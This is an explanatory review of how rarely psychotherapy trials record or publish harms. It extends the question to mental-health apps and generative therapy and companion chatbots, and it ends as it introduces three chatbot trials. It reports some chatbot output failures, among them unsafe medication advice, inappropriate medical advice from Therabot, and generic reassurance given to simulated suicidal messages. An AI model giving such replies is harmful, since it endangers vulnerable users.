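# Adverse effects missing from psychotherapy trials, and how harms from AI mental-health and companion products should be collected and disclosed

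## What counts as harm, and which AI products are meant

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental-health problems through talking and practical exercises, usually with a trained therapist over weeks or months. Decades of trials have shown that it helps many people with depression, anxiety and other disorders, but some people finish it worse off than they began. *No pain, no gain revisited* (2024) cites an estimate that this happens to between 5 and 10% of adults in clinical trials. Researchers have often failed to record or publish what happened to those people. Many people now take the same problems to AI chatbots, and the same difficulty arises in finding out whether the chatbots hurt some of them. One reason is that "harm" covers several different things.

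### One patient's case

Maria, an invented patient, starts therapy for depression after a year of quarrels with her husband. She scores 14 on a questionnaire where higher scores mean worse symptoms. In the third week, the therapist turns from the marriage to everything that went wrong in her childhood, and Maria goes home thinking that nothing in her life was ever right. The psychiatrist Michael Linden describes this kind of demoralisation in *Side effects of psychotherapy*, an interview in The Carlat Report. In the fifth week, Maria slips on ice, breaks her wrist and spends a night in hospital. Her husband moves out in the seventh week. Her score is 20 in the eighth week and 13 when therapy ends after sixteen weeks.

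Maria's broken wrist is an adverse event, which means any unwanted occurrence during a treatment or study, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is also a serious adverse event because it put her in hospital. The other grounds for classing an event as serious are death, danger to life and lasting disability. Her husband's departure is not serious in this technical sense, though it may matter far more to her than her wrist. Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues (2024) warn in *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* that these categories, which come from drug research, can miss important harms that are not medical events.

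Maria's demoralisation is an adverse effect if the therapy caused it. The term "adverse event" covers unwanted occurrences whether or not the treatment caused them. Deterioration is a worsening on a symptom scale by at least a stated amount between the start and a later point, so her rise from 14 to 20 qualifies if the researchers had set that amount at six points or fewer. The cause cannot be determined from the score. It could be her husband's leaving, the therapist's questions, or the ordinary course of depression.

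By the end, Maria is only one point better than at the start, which few clinicians would call an improvement. This is called non-response, and Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, count it among the negative effects of treatment because a therapy that does nothing may keep a patient from one that would have worked. A researcher who measured Maria only at the start and end would have seen the non-response but missed the deterioration in between.

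Suppose the therapist had pressed Maria for painful memories without training in how to handle them, or had started an affair with her. Klatte, Strauss and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, call the resulting harm a malpractice reaction and reserve "side effect" for harm caused by correct treatment. Harm from a correctly delivered method is a reason to change the method or warn patients about it, while harm from bad delivery calls for training, supervision or discipline. Some papers, such as *Mostly harmless?* (2024), go further and exclude bad delivery from the definition of an adverse effect. That is reasonable when judging a method, but less so when judging a service, because its patients are exposed to bad delivery too.

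Nobody can say for certain what made Maria worse. Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014), in *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, think that question is probably unanswerable for any individual, and look to comparisons between groups instead. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to the treatment under study or to a control group, which gets no treatment, a delayed one or a different one. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would produce, that is evidence that the treatment caused the difference. A trial registry is a public database where researchers enter a trial's plan before recruiting anyone, so that outsiders can later check the published results against it.

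Duggan and colleagues studied the subject because of one such comparison. In 2012 the data monitoring committee of a British trial of a problem-solving course for adults with personality disorder saw more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among people taking the course than in the control group. Each overdose alone would have looked like part of the disorder. A second committee could not rule out that the course was responsible, and stopped recruitment.

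Researchers use these terms loosely. Duggan and colleagues reserve "adverse event" for cases where the treatment is at least assumed to be the cause. Klatte and colleagues extend "adverse effects" to include non-response. Parry, Crawford and Duggan (2016), in *Iatrogenic harm from psychological therapies*, needed more than 14 search terms to find the relevant studies. Two papers may therefore report very different rates of harm only because they count different things.

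### Bergin's deterioration effect

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that patients in psychotherapy did no better than people who recovered without it. His critics had little evidence against this, because early studies found much the same average outcomes in treated and untreated groups. In 1966 Allen Bergin looked at how outcomes varied within each group. According to *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010), he found that in seven studies the untreated people mostly changed a little and had similar outcomes, while the treated people ranged from marked improvement to marked deterioration. Bergin named this the deterioration effect.

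An average can hide harm. Suppose ten untreated people each improve by 2 points, while of ten treated people, five improve by 8 points and five get worse by 4. Both groups improve by an average of 2 points, so someone who sees only the averages would conclude that the therapy did nothing, when it may have helped half of the patients and hurt the other half.

Barlow points out that Bergin had no statistical test for a difference in spread, that groups in studies of the time often differed in severity from the start, and that many "untreated" people were getting help elsewhere. But the same pattern appeared in seven unrelated studies, which supports Bergin's reading, and by 1971 he had counted 30 studies in which some treated patients deteriorated more than the comparison group did. The treatments had also lasted from months to years, so a temporary setback during therapy probably doesn't explain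 the deterioration.

Psychologists mostly focused on the patients who improved. If some patients improved far more than untreated people, Eysenck was wrong, and Barlow thinks this conclusion drew attention away from the patients who fared worst. The large trials of the following decades established that therapy works, but they still reported mainly averages and the share of patients who responded.

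### Distress that passes

In exposure treatment, a person with a phobia faces what she fears, and her anxiety usually rises before it falls. Counting every bad week as harm would make effective treatments look harmful. Duggan and colleagues therefore define harm as a sustained deterioration caused by the intervention, so that temporary discomfort during recovery does not count.

The reported rate of harm depends heavily on how harm is defined. *How Does Therapy Harm?* (2019) cites two surveys. In one, 50.9% of 564 clients of a low-intensity therapy reported some adverse experience during treatment. In the other, 5% of 14,587 patients of Britain's National Health Service reported lasting bad effects. The surveys covered different people and used different questions, so the gap between the figures does not measure how much distress fades. Quoting either figure as the overall rate of harm from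 therapy would be misleading.

Taher and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts in digital mental health, 18 of whom completed the final round. Of these, 89% agreed that short-term distress from facing painful experiences is part of therapy and should not count as an adverse event. But 83% also agreed that it can lead to harm and that someone has to monitor it. Researchers can accommodate both views by recording the distress and its date, without classifying it as harm, and then checking whether it passed. Without that record, they can't find out whether it led to harm.

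Another reason to record distress during treatment is that the people who judge it normal are often the ones giving the treatment. Many therapists regard some worsening as natural, according to *Deterioration in mental health* (2026), a study of patients' own accounts. Few of the patients described it that way, and most talked about getting worse as separate from their treatment.

Patients' approval is also an unreliable guide to harm. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an American experiment that began before the Second World War, counsellors supported boys at risk of delinquency for up to five years. Barlow lists it among the early studies that found little effect in either direction. Duggan and colleagues summarise a follow-up thirty years later, which found that counselling had made no difference in 59% of the matched pairs of boys. In the other 41%, the counselled boys had done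 worse, with more early deaths, alcoholism, mental disorder and repeat offending. Yet the boys and their parents had been grateful for the help. Patients can also report lasting bad effects when no adverse event or worsened score shows them, which Parry, Crawford and Duggan call patient-experienced harm.

### What silence in a trial report can mean

Published trials often do not mention harm at all. None of the completed trials of psychological treatment that Duggan and colleagues examined mentioned an adverse event in its final report. They give three possible explanations: nothing bad happened, something bad happened but nobody recognised it or wrote it down (under-recording), or the researchers wrote it down but left it out of the published account (selective reporting). A reader usually cannot tell which from the publication alone.

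When a paper doesn't mention any harms, the explanation that none occurred is credible only if the paper describes how the researchers looked for them. Failing to record harms and failing to publish them need different remedies, because the information exists only in the second case.

Researchers must prevent under-recording before the first participant arrives, by deciding which events count and planning to ask every participant about them at set times (active collection), instead of noting only what people happen to mention (passive collection). Stricter publication rules would not solve this problem. One protocol that Duggan and colleagues read stated in advance that staff would record no adverse events, so publishing all of that trial's data would have told readers nothing more about harm.

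Selective reporting leaves traces that an outsider can look for by comparing the paper with the registry entry, writing to the researchers, or seeking documents that a regulator holds. Sometimes the results can also be corrected statistically. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. In the trials that reported nausea and vomiting, patients on the drug had 1.5 times the risk of the comparison group, with a margin of error (0.71 to 3.15) wide enough to include no difference. After a correction for results that researchers had probably withheld, the estimate rose to 1.9 times, and the margin (1.08 to 3.59) no longer included equal risk. The correction rests on assumptions about who withheld what, but it also uses data from other trials that did publish the result.

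Kirkham and colleagues also grade missing harm results by the risk of biased reporting. A paper gets "high risk" if it makes clear that the researchers measured a particular harm but gives no result, and "no risk" if it states plainly that nobody measured that harm. These grades are easy to misread, because a trial can get the best one when its staff never looked for the harm.

### Three groups of AI product

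Conversational AI products reach people in distress by different routes, and it helps to sort them by what the maker offers.

A therapy chatbot is a conversational program that its maker builds and offers to treat or relieve a mental-health problem. A current example is Therabot, which the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth have developed. *Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care* (Hughes, 2026) reports on their plans for it. Therabot generates its own replies, as ChatGPT does, while older therapy chatbots chose from sentences that people had written beforehand.

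General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are made for many uses, and some people use them for emotional support. The numbers are large. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, advice on coping or other help with their mental health, according to research that Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports. Among users in severe psychological distress the share is almost half. (Both are shares of people who already use such tools, and so say nothing direct about adults in general.)

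A companion product, such as Luka's Replika, is offered as a friend, a partner or a character to relate to. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one American state and found that more than half already used chatbots. In every classroom, roughly two to four children said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. These findings concern chatbots generally, but they bear on the appeal of companion products.

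The boundaries between products follow the maker's stated purpose, but users ignore them. Someone can confide in a companion as she would in a therapist, or ask ChatGPT for a course of exposure exercises. The stated purpose still matters in law. Taher and colleagues explain that British medical-device rules cover digital products intended to treat mental ill health, but not those that promise the general public better well-being. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* tells clinicians that their patients increasingly use chatbots for emotional support. A researcher who sees a patient get worse in therapy may therefore need to consider a chatbot among the possible causes, and may need to consider therapy when a chatbot user gets worse.

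Chatbots require one more term, "output failure", which means an unsafe or wrong reply, whether or not it harms the user. If Maria asks a chatbot about her antidepressants and it tells her to stop taking them at once, that is an output failure even if she ignores the advice. She could also get steadily worse over months of conversation without a reviewer finding anything wrong with any single reply. Counting output failures is therefore different from counting users who got worse, and a developer can count output failures from its own records without contacting users.

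The older terms apply easily to a trial of Therabot, because participants enrol, fill in a questionnaire at the start and can fill in another later. People who use ChatGPT or Replika outside a trial have no starting score, so nobody can measure their deterioration if they get worse, and nobody will record an adverse event unless someone asks them or they complain.

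## How much psychotherapy trials leave out

Researchers running a trial can ask every participant about harm, but published reports of psychotherapy trials seldom show that anyone did. Since 2004, several teams have collected trial reports or plans and counted how many contain information about harm. Their results range from none of the trials to about two thirds, largely because the teams counted different things.

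### Comparisons with drug trials

The first audit, *Safety reporting in randomized trials of mental health interventions* (Papanikolaou, Churchill and colleagues, 2004), covered mental-health treatments of every kind. The team drew 200 entries at random from a register of mental-health trials, which yielded 142 randomised trials, 103 of them involving drugs. They judged that 21.4% of the drug trials reported adequate information about adverse events. None of the other 39 trials reached even the lower grade of "partially adequate".

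Even the drug trials reported little about safety. On average, their results sections gave it a tenth of a page, and 58.3% of the reports gave more space to the authors' names and affiliations. The team also graded how well trials reported toxicity found in laboratory tests, and the non-drug trials again scored zero. That second zero means little for talking treatments, since a therapist has no reason to order blood tests.

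Ten years later, *Frequency of reporting of adverse events in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Vaughan, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) compared 45 articles from high-impact journals, of which 15 were on medication, 15 on psychotherapy and 15 on the two combined. According to the National Elf Service (2014), a website that summarises mental-health research, all the medication articles and 60% of the psychotherapy articles mentioned a possible or actual adverse event somewhere. In the results sections, where events that had actually happened would be reported, the figures were 100% and 40%.

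The combined trials are the most telling part of this audit because the same researchers treated the same patients with both a drug and a therapy. Of the 15 articles, 13 discussed adverse events of the drug, but only nine discussed those of the therapy. The true gap may be wider, because when an article didn't make clear which treatment it meant, Vaughan and colleagues counted it as discussing adverse events of both.

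In all the articles combined, 28 of 30 (93%) discussed adverse events of medication and 18 of 30 (60%) discussed those of psychotherapy. Vaughan and colleagues express this as an odds ratio of 9.33. The odds are 28 to 2 (14) for medication and 18 to 12 (1.5) for psychotherapy, and 14 divided by 1.5 is 9.33. Other comparisons in the paper gave ratios of up to 20.99. 93% is only about one and a half times 60%, so *Why prudence is needed when interpreting articles reporting clinical trial results* (Dal-Ré, Bobes and Cuijpers, 2017) misreads these ratios when it describes drug trials as "9 to 20 times more likely" to report adverse events. The 9.33 estimate is also very imprecise because there are so few articles, and its margin of error runs from 1.87 to 46.66.

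A larger gap appeared in an audit of 60 studies of a single condition, persistent depressive disorder, in which depression lasts for years (*Adverse event methods were heterogeneous and insufficiently reported in randomized trials*, 2016). Thirty-nine of 42 drug studies reported some information about adverse events, as did seven of nine studies that included both drugs and therapy, but only one of nine studies of psychotherapy alone did. All of these patients had the same disorder, so a difference in diagnosis cannot explain the gap.

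### Signs that anyone looked

Jonsson, Alaie and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials of psychological interventions*, searched two large databases for all trials of psychological treatments from 2010 in patients with mental or behavioural disorders, and found 132. Two reviewers then searched the full reports for any sign that the researchers had monitored harm to individual patients, and found it in 28 of the 132 reports (21%).

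Fifteen of those 28 reports covered only deterioration, and the National Elf Service notes that just three of the fifteen gave the number of patients who deteriorated. Another four briefly stated that no adverse events had occurred. Five reported adverse events without fully explaining how the researchers had collected them. Only four reports, 3% of the total, described both the events and the method.

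Those four trials show that active collection was feasible in 2010, and with very different patients. One team used a checklist in a trial of therapy for traumatised children, and another asked children with Tourette disorder a fixed series of questions. The third team measured trauma symptoms at the end of every exposure session. In the fourth trial, of a two-year family programme for schizophrenia, a psychiatrist checked for relapse every month.

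Half of the trials on post-traumatic stress disorder considered adverse events, compared with at most a quarter of the trials on any other diagnosis. The National Elf Service suggests that PTSD researchers already recognize that their patients can come to harm. If so, whether trials record harms depends partly on what researchers expect to find. One of the reports without any monitoring described its treatment as "not deemed harmful".

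Duggan and colleagues studied 82 trials funded between 1995 and 2013 by the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), Britain's main public funder of psychotherapy trials. None of the final reports from the 14 completed psychological trials mentioned an adverse event. The team also read 37 protocols, the detailed plans researchers write before a trial begins, for psychological trials.

The paper gives two counts of how many of these 37 protocols mentioned adverse events. The count in the text is 17 (46%), but the figures in the table add up to 19 (51%): two of seven protocols for completed trials, 17 of 28 for trials in progress and none of two for trials awaiting publication. The text apparently leaves out the two protocols from completed trials. By either count, about half of the protocols didn't mention adverse events.

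Duggan and colleagues also conclude that drug trials did better, but the final reports are weak evidence for this. The set included only five completed trials of drugs alone, and one of their reports mentioned adverse events. The protocols are stronger evidence, since ten of the 12 for drug trials mentioned adverse events.

Even when a protocol mentions adverse events, its list may not suit psychotherapy. Many of the psychological protocols took their list of events from research-ethics guidance written for drugs. Birth defects appeared in 39% of the lists, while only a few protocols mentioned self-harm, distress or a change in symptoms.

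### Larger and later samples

*Defining and Assessing Adverse Events and Harmful Effects in Psychotherapy Study Protocols* (Klatte, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) covers 115 protocols published between 2004 and 2017 for trials in adults with depression, anxiety, personality disorders and related conditions. Of these, 77 (67%) explicitly mentioned harm. Serious adverse events were mentioned in 62 and adverse events in 39, which means that many teams planned to record a hospital admission but had no plan for recording anything milder.

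*Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* (2023), by the same team, covers 85 trials that grew out of those protocols, with 14,420 participants. Of these trials, 60% explicitly reported harmful events, such as adverse events or the number of patients who deteriorated. The team estimates that more than one participant in ten has an adverse event and more than one in 21 has a serious one. These rates are rough because the trials defined and collected adverse events so differently. The trial reports also did not make clear whether most of the events were related to the therapy.

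Kirsi Honkalampi, Henna-Riikka Urhonen and Marianna Virtanen (2024) used existing reviews to find individual trials. The University of Eastern Finland's *Better identification of adverse effects could enhance the quality of psychotherapy* reports that 30% of the relevant studies mentioned possible negative outcomes, and that the review included 57 trials. It found no significant negative outcomes in those trials. This is mildly reassuring, but the 57 are a tiny fraction of all psychotherapy trials, and researchers who look for harm may also take the most care to prevent it.

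The lowest figure from a large sample is in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), which covers 2,231 entries for psychological interventions on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. Only 3.4% of them contained explicit information on monitoring for negative effects. The review team also wrote to researchers whose entries had none. More of them had monitored harm than the registry suggested, although often inadequately. Those who had not most often said they did not know enough about how to do it.

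### Why the percentages differ

| Audit | Documents | What a document needed to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papanikolaou and colleagues | 39 reports of non-drug trials | Adequate information on adverse events | 0% |
| Duggan and colleagues | 14 final reports | Mention of an adverse event that occurred | 0% |
| Jonsson and colleagues | 132 reports | Adverse events and the method of collecting them | 3% |
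| *Better Safe Than Sorry* | 2,231 registry entries | Explicit information on monitoring | 3.4% |
| Jonsson and colleagues | 132 reports | Any sign of monitoring | 21% |
| University of Eastern Finland | Trials found through earlier reviews | Mention of possible negative outcomes | 30% |
| Vaughan and colleagues | 30 articles | Mention of a possible or actual adverse event | 60% |
| *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* | 85 reports | Explicit report of harmful events | 60% |
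| Klatte and colleagues | 115 protocols | Any explicit treatment of harm | 67% |

Much of the spread comes from whether a review counted articles that mentioned harm, monitored it or fully reported it. An article that warns in its introduction that exposure can upset some patients, but doesn't mention harm again, would pass Vaughan's test and fail both of Jonsson's. If it added that no adverse events had occurred, it would count among Jonsson's 21% but not among the 3%, because readers would not know how anyone had checked.

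The same problem occurs in general medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the standard guideline for reporting trials, cites a review of 133 reports in leading medical journals, 89% of which mentioned adverse events. Yet 27% of the articles gave no information on severe events, and 48% did not report whether any patients had left the trial because of an adverse event.

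The estimates also depend on which trials were sampled. Klatte's samples began with researchers who had published a full plan, which few psychotherapy researchers did at the time. Dal-Ré and colleagues cite a review of 112 psychotherapy trials from 2010 to 2014, of which only 18% were registered before they began. Klatte's trials were therefore probably better run than most, and 60% is probably too high for psychotherapy trials in general. Vaughan's articles came from high-impact journals, and Jonsson and colleagues found that how likely a report was to contain harm information varied with the journal's impact factor. By contrast, the registry entries in *Better Safe Than Sorry* include low-threshold interventions as well as treatments, and monitoring was rarer among the low-threshold interventions.

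Duggan's zero and Vaughan's 60% are harder to reconcile, since both tests look lenient. If 60% of all psychotherapy reports mentioned harm, a random sample of 14 would almost always include at least one that did. But Duggan and colleagues looked for events that had occurred, while Vaughan's team also accepted a discussion of events that might occur.

Readers of a trial report usually want to know what harm occurred and how the researchers looked for it. Jonsson's 3% is the most relevant figure, though it describes trials published in 2010.

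### Whether reporting has improved

Papanikolaou and colleagues found that the reporting of harms had not improved over time in the trials they read. The odds of adequate reporting fell slightly with each decade, but chance could explain the drop. In 2004 the CONSORT group published ten recommendations on reporting harms, including that researchers who recorded no adverse events should say so. Duggan and colleagues saw little sign that the recommendations had affected the trials they reviewed. The audit of studies on persistent depressive disorder found no substantial change either, and nearly all of its psychotherapy studies had come out after the recommendations.

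Coverage of adverse events has improved more clearly in trial protocols than in published reports. In Duggan's table, two of seven protocols for completed psychological trials mentioned adverse events, compared with 17 of 28 for trials still in progress. In *Adverse event recording failed to reflect potential harms* (2021), Papaioannou, Cooper and colleagues looked again at NIHR-funded trials and found that 95 of 151 protocols (63%) planned to record adverse events. Their sample included programmes to change lifestyle and behaviour, so the difference between the two audits is not a clean measure of change over time. Klatte's protocols and the registry entries in *Better Safe Than Sorry* also show more attention to harm in recent years.

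Jonsson's 21% for 2010 cannot be compared with the 60% in Klatte's follow-up, because the two teams applied different tests to different kinds of trial. Repeating Jonsson's count on a recent year of trials would be a much better way to find out whether reporting has increased.

*Contextualizing the negative effects of psychotherapy* (Rosendahl, Klatte and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid rise in publications on negative effects over the past decade. But Simply Psychology's *The Unspoken Risks of Psychotherapy*, drawing on a 2025 review of those publications by some of the same researchers, reports that numerous major reviews found most studies give no safety data at all. *Mostly harmless?* also sees no rapid or substantial progress in the 15 years before 2024.

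The audits of 2025 and 2026 cover narrower fields, and their results are mixed:

- **Psilocybin with psychotherapy.** *Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for psychiatric conditions*, from November 2025, covers 24 trials of this psychedelic drug. The median trial followed half of the CONSORT recommendations on harms, the range ran from 19% to 100%, and quality appeared to rise over time. Since these are also drug trials, they say little about therapy alone.
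- **Behavioural activation.** In this treatment, people with depression plan and carry out rewarding activities. *Efficacy and safety of behavioural activation on depression*, a 2025 review of its use in people who also have a chronic physical illness, found data on adverse events in three of 12 trials. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression*, from June 2026, found such data in all but one of a handful of trials.
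- **Physical activity.** *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits?*, from September 2026, concerns exercise programmes for people with neurodevelopmental disorders such as intellectual disability. Only 58 of 309 studies described any monitoring of adverse events, and 44 of those 58 relied on passive collection.

Of the exercise studies, 19% described monitoring for harms, close to the share Jonsson found for psychotherapy. Neither field's treatments need a drug regulator's approval, which suggests that the weakness may not be unique to psychotherapy.

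Two trial protocols from 2026 both mention adverse events, but they show how far current practice varies in collecting them. An audit that only counted such mentions would miss the difference. In *Efficacy of blended digital and face-to-face psychotherapy compared to enhanced psychotherapy*, a trial for people with distressing physical symptoms, therapists will go through a checklist at sessions 1, 5, 10 and 15, and study staff will repeat it after treatment and at follow-up. The protocol names seven kinds of serious adverse event and adds others, such as suicidal thoughts, that fall short of the formal definition. In *Transdiagnostic metacognitive therapy compared to disorder-specific cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders*, the researchers anticipate no harms specific to their trial. Therapists will monitor patients' condition and suicide risk during treatment, and they and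 other staff will report suicide, suicide attempts, self-harm and hospital admissions when they discover them. The researchers promise to publish what they record but do not describe any set questions about milder harms.

### Failure to record and failure to publish

The evidence for under-recording comes mainly from the trials' plans, because the final reports alone do not show whether harms went unrecorded or were recorded but not reported. About half of the psychological protocols Duggan examined did not mention adverse events, and a third of those Klatte examined did not address harm at all. *Better Safe Than Sorry* surveyed researchers, some of whom said they had not monitored harm because they lacked the knowledge. As the same survey showed, a few may have kept records that their plans did not mention, but it is unlikely that most did.

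Deliberate withholding is much harder to show because the published article must be compared with a record of the event. Drug research often has such a record. Dal-Ré and colleagues cite a comparison of registry results with journal articles for antidepressants and antipsychotics. Of the events that drug companies had recorded, the articles included only 57% of the serious adverse events, 38% of the deaths and 47% of the suicides.

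Nobody can make that comparison for most psychotherapy trials, because few were registered before they began. Even the American National Institutes of Health did not require the psychotherapy trials it funded to register and publish their results until 2017. Dal-Ré and colleagues cite a review of 112 trials in which only 5% were judged free of bias in which outcomes the researchers chose to publish. This is reason to suspect that some psychotherapy researchers have also left out harms, but the finding concerns outcomes in general and does not show that anyone did.

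In Duggan's table, two of the completed psychological trials had mentioned adverse events in their protocols, but neither mentioned any in its final report. Any of Duggan's three explanations for not mentioning them could apply, and two trials are too few to show a pattern.

Researchers who omit results may not mean to hide anything. *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes interviews with 59 investigators whose trials had been included in medical reviews. Most of those who had left out non-significant results were largely unaware of how such omissions distort the evidence as a whole. The effect on readers is the same whether or not the omission is deliberate, but training would help researchers who don't understand the problem and would do little to stop those who conceal results on purpose.

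### Whether therapy still helps on average

The finding that psychotherapy helps people on average still stands. Klein, Rozental and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse Events of Psychological Interventions*, call psychotherapy's effectiveness "undisputed" but complain that researchers have only recently begun to assess adverse events. Both can be true because a patient whose depression score worsens reduces the treated group's average improvement, whether or not anyone fills in an adverse-event form.

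*Mostly harmless?* reports that about 43% of adults with depression reach remission with psychotherapy, compared with 33% of those receiving usual care and 23% of those in passive control groups. Unreported adverse events would not change these percentages, but other faults in the trials might. Most of the trials carry some risk of bias, and Dal-Ré and colleagues cite two analyses in which adding unpublished trials reduced the estimated effect of psychotherapy on depression by 25 to 29%.

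The argument has limits, since a depression score may miss a broken marriage or growing dependence on the therapist, and patients who drop out because therapy is hurting them may never fill in the last questionnaire. An average can also hide the patients who got worse, as Bergin found.

Better records could favour therapy. One of the trials in the 2026 review of lay workers recorded nine serious adverse events among people who received behavioural activation and ten among those who did not, or 4% in each group. Without the control group's figure, the nine events might have seemed to be caused by the treatment.

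The missing data matter most when someone has to choose between treatments. Many psychological treatments work about equally well, and Klein and colleagues expect that patients and clinicians might one day choose among them by safety. *Mostly harmless?* criticises the Australian and New Zealand guideline on mood disorders, which recommends six kinds of psychotherapy for acute depression but hardly discusses their adverse effects. At least ten randomised trials supported each of the six, but far fewer trials had measured harm comprehensively. The article calls for more guarded recommendations and for patients, clinicians and independent researchers to write consensus statements on adverse effects until better trials exist.

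The evidence is good enough to recommend therapy over no treatment, but not to claim that therapy is safer than medication. Antidepressants are about as effective as psychotherapy for acute depression, and they have a long list of known side effects because regulators require companies to report them. Therapy has a much shorter list, and nobody yet knows how much of the difference is due to the treatments and how much to the record-keeping.

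## Whether trials of mental-health apps and chatbots do the same

In principle, data on harm are easier to collect from app users than from therapy patients, because an app can show every user the same question every week and a chatbot's conversations leave a written record. Yet most trials of these products have published little about harm, and reviews put the share that report it in much the same range as for psychotherapy trials.

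### Mental-health apps

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) found 171 clinical trials of mental-health apps, of which 55 (32%) reported adverse events. Trials in people with schizophrenia and trials of apps that track symptoms were more likely to report them. As with the psychotherapy trials on post-traumatic stress disorder, researchers seem to look for harm mainly where they already expect it.

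Some of the trials reported enough data to calculate how many participants deteriorated. Across 13 groups of app users, 6.7% did (margin of error 4.3 to 10.1%). The odds of deterioration were about a fifth lower than in the control groups (odds ratio 0.79, margin of error 0.62 to 1.01). That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so apps may protect some people from getting worse or may have no effect. A large increase in deterioration looks unlikely in the trials that measured it, but rates could have been higher in those that didn't.

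Reporting is no better in studies of young people. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 37 studies, published between 2019 and 2024, of digital self-help for people aged roughly 10 to 24. Twelve described how the researchers assessed adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome. Self-help programmes run without a clinician, so there may be nobody to notice if a 15-year-old stops logging in because the exercises upset her.

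Trials of digital interventions seem more likely to mention adverse events when they include in-person support. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, found that six of seven trials with in-person support mentioned adverse events, compared with five of 11 with only remote support. However, the trials with in-person support didn't report more events.

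Some studies rely on dropout figures instead. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, a 2025 review of studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly record their mood, found that 15 of 77 studies reported adverse events. All 15 did so by counting dropouts, which misses anyone who was harmed but stayed. Only two studies stated that no adverse events had occurred.

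Dropout also weakens trials that do measure harm. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports adverse-event data for 58.8% of the control group but only 40.3% of the app group. Among those followed up, suicidal thoughts were about equally common in the two groups (22.7% with the app and 24.4% without), as was deterioration. But people who feel worse may be more likely to delete the app, in which case the true rates among app users would be higher.

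An app can also make harm look more common than it is. *The impact of mobile health interventions on patients with schizophrenia*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found more adverse events among app users than among controls. The apps kept prompting users to report their symptoms, while controls had only ordinary appointments, so app users had many more chances to mention a bad night or a spell of anxiety. A false difference of this kind is called unequal detection. The reviewers planned to check for it by analyzing only trials in which both groups were monitored equally closely, but there were too few.

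Researchers who ask carefully about adverse effects in these trials do find them. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Taher, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of EMPOWER, an app that helps people with psychosis notice early signs of relapse. Of its 74 participants, 11 had adverse events related to the app, most of which a count of relapses alone would have missed. Several said that the regular questions made them brood on being unwell, and two became more paranoid. One went into hospital briefly with a physical complaint, which they attributed partly to feeling overwhelmed by installing the app.

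The checks can be simple. In *USleep*, a 2026 trial of audio exercises for poor sleepers, the researchers asked about lasting negative effects and counted people whose sleep had clearly worsened. Twelve people, or 3.6% of those who had downloaded the app, reported a negative effect, including one who had come to rely on the app to fall asleep. Of the 408 who completed the follow-up, ten were sleeping clearly worse, one in the control group and nine across the three app groups. These numbers are too small to show that the app was responsible, but other researchers can combine them with their own results.

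### From scripted to generative chatbots

Early claims that chatbots were safe relied on very few studies. *Effectiveness and Safety of Using Chatbots to Improve Mental Health* (2020) pooled 12 studies, only two of which had assessed safety. Because nobody had reported any harm, both concluded that chatbots were safe. The reviewers said more research was needed before anyone drew firm conclusions.

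Developers of scripted chatbots had some reason to worry less about harm, since they could read every possible reply in advance. But users can get worse, or put off seeing a doctor, even when every reply is sound.

Later trials also reported little about harm. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, reviewed 14 studies of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT, in which people practise changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. Their summary table marks safety as "not reported" for 13. The exception is the Therabot trial, for which the table notes only that Therabot had a way of detecting crises, a precaution that gives no information about harm. The review was mainly about whether chatbots work, so Im and Woo may have missed brief mentions of safety in some studies.

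The most thorough review of generative chatbots, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in 21 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Most described technical precautions. For example, 12 of the chatbots had extra training on selected material such as therapy transcripts. Only two studies, the Therabot trial and a trial of a chatbot called Woebot, reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events. None of the 21 defined what an adverse event would be for a chatbot user.

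Without a definition, different problems are given the same name. Olisaeloka and colleagues themselves list inappropriate medical advice from Therabot as an adverse event, though in the terms used here it is an output failure. Some of the other failures they describe could not have harmed anyone directly. For instance, HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance.

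### Three trials of generative chatbots

Three randomised trials show what the better monitoring involves. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues) tested Therabot. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a generative version of Woebot with the older scripted version. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested Limbic Care, an app with a chatbot that guides people through CBT exercises.

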